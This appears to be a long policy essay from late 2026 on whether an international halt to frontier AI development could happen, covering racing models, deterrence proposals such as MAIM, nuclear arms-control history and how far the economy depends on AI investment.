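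Krueger expects the change to be abrupt for a different reason. He thinks there is little room between a public too calm to demand anything substantial and one so upset that getting rid of advanced AI chips seems moderate. People would distrust rules that only experts could follow, whereas "stop" is simple. If he is right, weak regulation today is little evidence of how far away a halt is. But some politicians have already found a position in between. Congressman Josh Gottheimer responded to the summer's incidents by asking for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). Others avoided the subject. After Senator Sanders called for a pause in August, reporters asked nearly 20 possible presidential candidates about AI, and MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026)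 records one direct answer.

### Pichai's self-correcting risk

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes a simpler version of the general argument in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* (June 2025). If "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, is high, he expects people everywhere to end up working together to lower it. He calls this a "self-modulating aspect" of the risk and has "a lot of faith in humanity rising up to meet that moment".

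It is unclear how high Pichai thinks the risk is. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self modulating safety theory* (2025) quotes him as saying "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The podcast's transcript, which comes with a warning about possible errors, has "that doesn't mean I think" before those words, which reverses the meaning. His argument is the same either way, because it is about what people would do if the risk were high.

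Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticise the remark in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They call it insane for the head of a company to race towards a technology he thinks endangers everyone while hoping that humanity will rally against it. They also see the remark as part of a pattern in which people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem, while policymakers in Washington tell them that the companies have their AI under control. If each group expects the other to act, the danger can grow without anyone rallying against it.

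Some of this has changed since 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares reported then that Congress mostly didn't believe the companies were really trying to build superintelligence. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field, because they did not think they could safely slow down on their own. Asking for help publicly is better than silently assuming it will come, but the companies kept building while they asked. A risk can correct itself as Pichai hopes only if people recognise it in time and somebody is both willing and able to reduce it.

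### Why a later pause might be worth more

Even someone who could have a pause today might prefer a later one. In an April 2026 discussion of the Better Futures essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant asked why the philosopher Will MacAskill favoured pausing after human-level AI arrived instead of now. The participant thought an immediate pause would give people time to work out, among other things, how to make AI systems competent advisers on moral questions. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which published the essays, replied that a pause would be much more beneficial, "plausibly by 10x", once AI was capable enough to help with such problems. Given the choice, he would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He described all this as very tentative, and supported efforts to bring a pause closer in the meantime.

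If a later pause is worth ten times as much, it is the better bet as long as its chance of happening is more than a tenth as large. For example, if an international pause has a 5% chance now and a 1% chance in two years, the later one has twice the expected value. The money and enforcement factors Dickens describes would have to reduce the odds by a factor of more than ten to make the earlier pause the better bet. But the calculation leaves out the chance of a catastrophe during the wait, and the tenfold figure is a guess about one kind of research.

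In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Davidson was asked in reply why there should be only one pause, since an early one could set a precedent and build the institutions for a later one. He answered that he normally thinks of having "limited chips to spend on pausing", because less responsible developers catch up during a pause and because people alive today want to live to see AI's benefits. He granted that pausing now might make another pause more likely, but worried that it would make one less likely if nothing useful came of it. He thought a pause shortly after GPT-4, for example, would have achieved almost nothing useful.

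The participant also doubted that AI would help where help was most needed. Developers train models best on tasks with plenty of data or feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy and long-term strategy have neither. AI might even slow these subjects down by producing bad arguments that sound convincing. Davidson expected AI to speed up philosophy less than mathematics and coding, but more than the experimental sciences, since philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

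The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours a late pause, based on a model of what would be best for people who already exist. For many settings of the model, the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Someone who gives more weight to future generations would presumably accept a longer delay. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, which matters a lot if the pause has to happen during an emergency.

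The case for waiting is weaker than the tenfold figure suggests, for two reasons. First, AI that is a good research assistant today will probably be a better one next year, so there is always some reason to wait longer, and the decision to stop waiting has to rest on a judgement about danger. Second, a late pause is most valuable if researchers can use the best models for safety work. If the most alarming model has to be switched off, as it might under Scher and colleagues' agreement, researchers would have to use weaker ones.

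### Whether a late halt would work

A plan to stop near the danger relies on being able to stop quickly. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme in which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they fail. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes are slower than expected.

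The means of halting AI would include treaties, inspections and some way to track computing power. Alarm can persuade governments to fund these, but they take time to build. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. This was the reasoning behind the July letter from AI company employees. In its response, OpenAI accepted that the world may need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", which if anything makes the preparations more urgent.

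Rivals also have to fear the same thing. When American AI companies began urging a slowdown in September, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). Smith thinks China and the remaining sceptics still need to be "properly scared". Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. On that estimate, a late halt by the United States alone would end before superintelligence could be made safe.

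Krueger's argument about self-preservation is the best reason to think a late halt might hold. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would gain nothing by secretly building it, so an agreement among governments that all believed this would need much less policing than most treaties. But some governments could share the alarm and still think, as Amodei does, that careful developers can build AI safely, and those governments would have a reason to cheat.

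## The case that visible AI power leads to racing

A government that watches AI become more powerful may conclude that it would be too dangerous to let a rival lead. Demonstrations of AI's abilities that were supposed to build support for a halt would then speed up development. On this view, many people who see what AI can do, especially in armies and intelligence agencies, notice its power before its danger.

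Racing means speeding up AI development for fear that a rival will build powerful AI first. A racing government may still want everyone to stop, but it will not want to stop alone.

### Securitisation and the "valley of doom"

Scholars of international relations use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to the nation's survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes the standard definition from a 1998 book by Barry Buzan and colleagues, which calls it a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". Once an issue has been presented this way, ordinary objections about jobs, privacy or expense carry much less weight.

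Whether securitisation helps or hinders a halt depends on what officials think the threat is. The exceptional measure could be a halt if they fear superintelligence itself, but it is more likely to be a crash programme if they fear China having superintelligence.

The second fear can outweigh the first even in a government that takes extinction seriously. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine the United States on the verge of building superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would then go ahead, because that carries the smaller risk. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, holding back would be safer.

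A government might come to slow AI down in roughly three ways. First, a large coalition could form around ordinary worries about jobs, fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. This route requires hardly any understanding of superintelligence, but it works only while national security does not override domestic politics. It may also restrict the sale of AI more than its development, so companies would keep much stronger models in-house than they release. Second, leaders could become frightened of AI itself. Third, security officials could decide that a race would endanger their own country.

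Those who expect visible AI power to lead to racing fear a "valley of doom" between little awareness and full awareness. A government that has barely thought about superintelligence can still respond to ordinary worries about AI, or take modest steps against extinction, as Britain did when it founded its AI Safety Institute. A government that fully understands the danger would want to stop everyone from building superintelligence. A government in between sees that superintelligence might decide who dominates the world, but not that its builders might lose control of it. At that stage, security arguments outweigh the ordinary worries, and fear of AI itself is still too weak to replace them. The only remaining restraint is the threat of attacks on data centres, which could fail if American officials believed that nobody could attack theirs, or suspected China of hiding some.

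Campaigners who tell a government how powerful AI could become therefore risk making things worse if officials take in only that part of the message.

But "awareness" covers several beliefs, and the valley depends on the order in which officials acquire them. A government that learned about loss of control first might never enter the valley. Unfortunately, AI's power is probably easier to learn about, since somebody can demonstrate breaking into a computer network in an afternoon, while the danger of losing control of superintelligence has to be inferred from smaller failures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They note that this would lead states to underestimate the risk of rogue AI, but would also make them less likely to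 start a war to prevent a rival from building superintelligence.

Disasters can also speed up AI development, even when everyone takes them seriously. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down a country's hospitals. If people conclude that a model did it unprompted, the obvious remedy is to restrain models. But if they blame terrorists or China, they will want better AI for the defenders, and developers will get more money and fewer rules. Both explanations may fit the evidence in the first few days, so which one people accept will depend a lot on what they already believed.

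Security does not always take priority, however. In parts of the United States, attempts to put the COVID-19 emergency above everything else failed because of the economic damage. The dependence described earlier could similarly weaken a race as well as a halt, if voters objected to what they had to give up for a crash programme.

### A model of competing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which AI developers can get ahead by skimping on safety. Each of $n$ teams has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

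A team gets 1 for building a safe AI, $1 - e$ if another team builds one, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ stands for enmity, and at $e = 1$ a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining number, $\mu$, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.

Take two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, and suppose that neither knows how capable either of them is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster. With $n$ teams, the gain and the loss balance at

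$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Here it is exactly 1, so neither team takes any risk.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability $x$ then chooses a safety level of $x/2$. Weaker teams take more risk to make up for their weakness, and the overall chance of disaster is 33%.

Finally, suppose everyone knows everything, and the leader's capability is 1.5 and the rival's 1.2. To win, the rival's safety must be more than 0.3 below the leader's. The rival gets nothing by losing, so it will undercut the leader whenever it can. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, which the rival can't undercut by enough because safety can't go below zero. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. A leader who is ahead by 1 or more can keep full safety and still win. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of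 disaster is 42%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, but knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes it more dangerous here, because closely matched teams cut safety the most. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. It is a concern for frontier AI, where companies publish test scores with every release and can see roughly how close their rivals are. With low enmity and a small $\mu$, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

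The percentages mean little because they depend on the choice of $\mu$. Two hostile teams that know nothing run no risk if $\mu$ is 2, but a 50% risk if it is 1. A bigger limitation here is that no team in the model can stop. No team fears a disaster more than it fears losing to its worst enemy, either, so an alarming incident cannot make the teams more cautious. The model gives a good reason to think that visible progress makes a race riskier, but we cannot use it to predict whether alarm would end the race.

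### When a moratorium suits both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows both possibilities. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get $-C$. Unlike in the older model, $C$ can be larger than 1, so the catastrophe can be worse than victory is good.

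A racing state gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, so its safety level $s$ is 0.85. Another parameter, $\sigma$, represents uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When $\sigma$ is small, a state with even a slight lead is almost certain to win.

Let $q$ be a state's chance of losing if both choose the same policy, and let $B = (1-s)/\sigma$. If its rival is pausing, a state does better to pause as well once

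$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-\exp(-B)\right)q - 1$$

If its rival is racing, it does better to pause alone only once

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(\exp(B)-1\right)q - 1$$

For two evenly matched states with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The states race if they put the harm from a catastrophe below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if they put it above 8.9. Between the thresholds, each pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. A moratorium is then in both states' interest, but they need to trust each other or be able to check that the other has paused.

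Now suppose the race is unequal, and one state would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy. The leader would pause alone once $C$ reached about 1.4, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard would not pause until $C$ reached about 3.6. Between those values, it would race to overtake the paused leader, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

A moratorium is easier when winning matters less. If $W$ falls to 0.7, the thresholds for evenly matched states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. A moratorium is also easier when nobody is sure how to build superintelligence. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

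Visible progress could therefore undo a moratorium even while it frightens people. Suppose that two evenly matched states begin with $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. A mutual pause is stable because $C$ is above the threshold of about 0.8. Then a new model raises $C$ to 1.5, but also makes it much clearer how to build superintelligence, so $\sigma$ falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 1.6. Both governments are now 50% more frightened, but the pause collapses because $C$ is below the new threshold.

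Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic, because they think perceptions of $C$ are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the national safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence shows concern among experts and the public, which heads of government may not share. Their list also includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The model also assumes that both states put the same value on $C$. If only one of them is frightened, the other may race, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work.

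### National-security arguments for restraint

People who want the United States to race usually say that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be disastrous. They argue that a rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have strong reason to attack it. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals whose spies got in could steal the results and keep up, and rivals whose spies couldn't get in would have more reason to attack. Only very fast progress could give one state so large a lead, and people are most likely to lose control of AI when progress is fast. Even if the builders kept control, whoever commanded a system that could defeat any army could also use it to stage a coup at home.

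Katzke and Futerman therefore call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability $p$ expects $10p$ from holding back and $2p + (1-p)$ from racing. Holding back is better whenever $p$ is above about 11%, and even quite imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence.

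The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would not race. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. A government that trusts its own engineers might well believe it is in that game. A leader who expected to be in command might also find the concentration of power attractive.

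Another objection is that the decisive advantage may not exist. If rivals could steal the technology or protect their nuclear weapons from it, the main reason to race would disappear, but so would the main reason to fear a race this much.

Katzke and Futerman think that a treaty limited to superintelligence would be fairly easy to verify. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell the banned technology apart from civilian technology, and when armies and economies do not use it widely, because inspections then reveal few other secrets. A superintelligence project meets these conditions while nobody has finished one, but it may meet them less well as the same data centres and models come to serve customers, soldiers and AI researchers. If so, growing dependence would make a halt harder to verify as well as more expensive.

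*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt at dominance through AI, with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. If every state knows this, they argue, none will make the attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be fully automated AI research.

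Critics doubt that the threat would work. According to Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and gives a rival no obvious moment to strike. Developers could also move their work underground or spread it over many sites. And China might not dare to attack, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that chips and data centres are comparatively easy to watch, but that watching them probably isn't enough to tell how far a rival has got. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the threat depends on the assumption that outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time.

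Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that MAIM relies on striking before an attack, so it does not require weapons that survive one. They also do not think red lines must be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid. Finally, they expect months or years, not days, between fully automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

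Researchers at the RAND Corporation raised a more difficult objection. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers sabotage, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preparing for sabotage would still slow the state down and reveal its intentions. That seems true, but the effect is more a delay than a halt. A government that has lost a data centre can rebuild it, probably somewhere harder to hit.

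Still, they have a point about voluntary agreements. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and a credible threat might persuade them to negotiate. But MAIM would also operate late by design, since the case for sabotage is strongest when a rival is close to success. If the two sides had different red lines, they might find out only then, when the discovery would be dangerous.

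### Nuclear weapons and Sputnik

The nuclear arms race is the best-documented case of states responding to a frightening new technology.

| What happened | What people could see | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Enormous power and enormous harm | The Soviet Union sped up its bomb programme and tested a bomb four years later |
| First Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | A rival's power | The United States decided within five months to pursue the hydrogen bomb |
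| US hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, March 1954 | Harm from radioactive fallout | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty nine years later |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | A rival's power, with no harm | The United States created NASA and expanded science education within a year |
| Missile defences, 1960s | A power that might upset deterrence | The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, five years after Washington proposed talks |

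Hiroshima is the strongest evidence for the racing view, because nobody could miss the harm. Stalin had already approved a small atomic programme during the war, after spies reported on British and American work. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he greatly expanded it and put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge. His much-quoted remark that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power comes from a later account, not from a record of the meeting where he reportedly said it.

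In June 1946 the United States offered to give up the bomb. Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous atomic activities. Lewis-Jones's *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security* quotes him telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments. While they argued, the Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific and Soviet scientists kept working on a bomb of their own. By the end of the year the talks had stalled.

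Matthew Rendall, who also co-wrote the paper on the triple risk, thinks the two sides raced without agreeing that the danger was existential. In *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he writes that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin apparently never considered it. By the time people widely recognised the threat, armies and alliances had formed around the bomb, as in Collingridge's dilemma. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* offers a related explanation, that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to see such weapons as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Both accounts suggest that to avoid a race, leaders must both see the terrible harm and believe that their usual way of managing rivals will fail.

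The hydrogen bomb decision fits the racing view even better. In October 1949 an advisory committee under Robert Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme, and most of its members warned that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". Truman went ahead in January 1950. Nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb, so both its power and its harm were forecasts, but Truman could see that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb sooner than expected. The arrest of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, which popular accounts sometimes credit with provoking the decision, came two days after it.

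Sputnik was a small, harmless radio transmitter, but it alarmed Americans because the rocket that launched it could also carry a warhead to an American city. It accelerated an existing race, since Eisenhower had already made long-range missiles a top priority in 1955. It also helped persuade Americans, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was ahead. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on this "missile gap", and satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was well ahead.

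Restraint came more slowly and covered less. The 1954 test at Bikini showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, and one of the crew died that September. Campaigns against testing spread, and researchers later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 but resumed in 1961. The test ban treaty came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and historians still disagree about how much the crisis and years of protest each contributed. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which dealt with the fallout. Underground tests remained legal, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

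The ABM Treaty is the best example of Katzke and Futerman's kind of reasoning. Each side worried that if it built defences, the other would build more missiles to get through them, and each could check on the other by satellite. They agreed to limit defences to two sites each, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But the defences were expensive and might not have worked, so neither side gave up anything it relied on, and both kept adding warheads to their missiles.

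A halt to frontier AI would require much more than either treaty did. The closest nuclear parallel is probably the failed Baruch Plan, which would have required states to give up a new source of power before they had come to depend on it. A few famous cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a rival's success can change policy within months, while even partial restraint takes years.

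### AI races before 2026

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later popularised the idea that AlphaGo had been China's "Sputnik moment". The match probably made AI more prominent among Chinese officials, since Go is an ancient Chinese game and huge numbers of people watched. But Chinese industrial plans had already promoted AI in 2015, and the White House published its own AI strategy in October 2016, which gave Beijing another reason to respond. AlphaGo may have sped up the plan, but the plan might have existed without it.

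Google's reaction to ChatGPT is better documented, though it involves companies rather than states. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", although Sundar Pichai later said that he had not issued one himself. Google had held back a similar chatbot, partly out of concern for its reputation. It announced a competitor, Bard, in early February 2023, and the newspaper reported that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, since Google learned that a rival was level or ahead and loosened its precautions. However, Google was reacting to a popular product that mostly threatened its search business.

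In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly cost far less to train than comparable American models. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Most of Washington's important steps towards an AI race came before the market panic over DeepSeek's R1 model. A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for human-level AI in November 2024. Trump revoked Biden's safety order on 20 January, the day R1 came out, and ordered a new policy of American dominance in AI on 23 January. DeepSeek gave people who already wanted to race a strong example to cite. It may also have made later policy more aggressive, but nobody can say by how much.

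Rendall and his colleagues doubt that there was a two-sided race. They find little sign, at least in public, that China has been trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race was constructed almost entirely by US-associated actors. Some of those actors were technology companies, which stood to gain from lighter regulation. The American government did not consistently act as if it believed the story either, since it repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

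This weakens the claim that states automatically race when they see powerful AI. Up to 2025 both governments wanted to lead in AI, but that is an ordinary technological rivalry, which a state can pursue without staking its survival on reaching superintelligence first. However, a race can start when only one side believes in it. Rendall and colleagues warn that if Americans keep describing a race, China may feel compelled to join it.

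## How much now depends on continued AI progress

A halt to training would leave existing AI services running, so it would mainly hurt people who had staked money on future models, such as a bank that had lent for a half-built data centre. People quote figures for both the use of AI and investment in it to show how much the world depends on it, but the investment figures are the better guide to how much depends on continued progress. In late 2026, most of the money in AI is staked on future models.

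### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is the easiest frontier developer to examine because it had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue and customer numbers measure use of its existing models. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

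Anthropic's contracts for computing power are mostly a bet on the future. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic made agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft of the share-listing filing put the total at $518 billion, most of which Anthropic could not cancel. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts in the October filing, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the total at about $800 billion. The totals probably differ because of their dates and the deals they include. The most useful number for judging the effects of a halt is Tully's estimate that Anthropic must pay 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity.

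Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by Parekh's account, and its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Even if it spent both sums on the contracts, it would need almost $230 billion more. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year at that rate. Assuming the fixed payments are spread evenly over five years, they would come to $88 billion a year. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time.

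So Anthropic has to grow, but it doesn't necessarily need better models to do so, since it could sell the present ones to more people. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half went on serving customers, and most of the rest on research and development. Anthropic therefore spent under $3 billion on computing to serve customers who paid it $16.3 billion. Without its long-term contracts, it could stop developing new models and be extremely profitable for a while.

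An AI company that stopped alone would not expect its profits to last if its rivals carried on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which Anthropic claims that its business will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. That is a strong commercial reason not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to fear a halt that binds every company, although those slightly behind might use the time to catch up and cut prices.

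Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in its IPO, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That is about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so the buyers must expect a great deal of growth. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed 17% above that price on their first day, even though American share indexes had just reached seven-month lows.

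Anthropic's listing gives ordinary shareholders little formal power to prevent a halt. According to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one share held by the seven founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses a majority of the board. If the founders and trustees accepted a halt, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them, though they could sell their shares and complain to their representatives in Congress.

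### Borrowing to build data centres

Anthropic rents most of its computing power from much larger companies, which are spending even more. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Their investment is on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be the first time they invested more than their operations brought in.

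They are borrowing to make up the difference. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the large cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, though some of that must be for businesses other than AI.

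The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because chipmakers and cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend much of the money on chips and cloud computing. Trouble at one company can therefore spread quickly to its suppliers and lenders. The Bank warns that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue. A halt to frontier AI development would probably make investors do so immediately.

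In November, companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, then recovered some of it. The Bank found little effect on other markets, which is mildly reassuring about how large a fall the financial system can absorb. But this was only a partial test, because nobody cancelled the data centres that week, and a halt might lead to cancellations as well as lower share prices. The Bank thinks a worse shock might force investors to sell government bonds to cover their losses.

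### Why the boom adds so little to American output

The American economy appears to depend less on the AI boom than the scale of spending would suggest. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. Building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Including the rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

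The effect is small mainly because of imports. Spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which creates income abroad. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found a similar gap in the American accounts for 2025, when AI investment raised demand much more than it raised GDP. In Furman's simulation, the Federal Reserve also raises interest rates in response to the extra demand, which holds back house-building and other investment.

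The model is roughly symmetric. If the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman describes this as "nothing resembling a recession", but he stresses that it is one model and asks whether its prediction is right.

The simulation may well be too optimistic about a halt. People in it adjust their expectations according to past patterns in the data, but the announcement of a halt would change everyone's expectations on the same day. The simulation also leaves out AI's effect on productivity, though Furman considers the evidence so far for such an effect debatable and not large.

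Some people would gain from a halt, though that is unlikely to make them campaign for one. The Bank of England thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world, and Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that this investment has made memory chips more expensive. Less investment would make borrowing cheaper for home buyers and governments, and memory cheaper for phone makers.

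### Users and businesses

More than a billion people use AI, but that includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month, so it is a poor measure of what users would lose without it. There is better evidence for American businesses. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms were using AI only lightly or not at all, and the effects on jobs and productivity were still small. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so use has probably risen since.

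Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Nolan, and Parekh attributes much of the company's growth to tools for programmers and large companies. A small number of firms seem to depend heavily on frontier models, while many others are still trying them out.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an order in June was a rare direct test of dependence on existing models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that firms that had built the models into their production systems were interrupted in the middle of tasks. Buying access through a large cloud company did not help, because the order applied to the models themselves. The more widely used of the two returned for international customers on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. This is good evidence that sudden withdrawal is disruptive,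 but we can learn very little from it about a halt to training.

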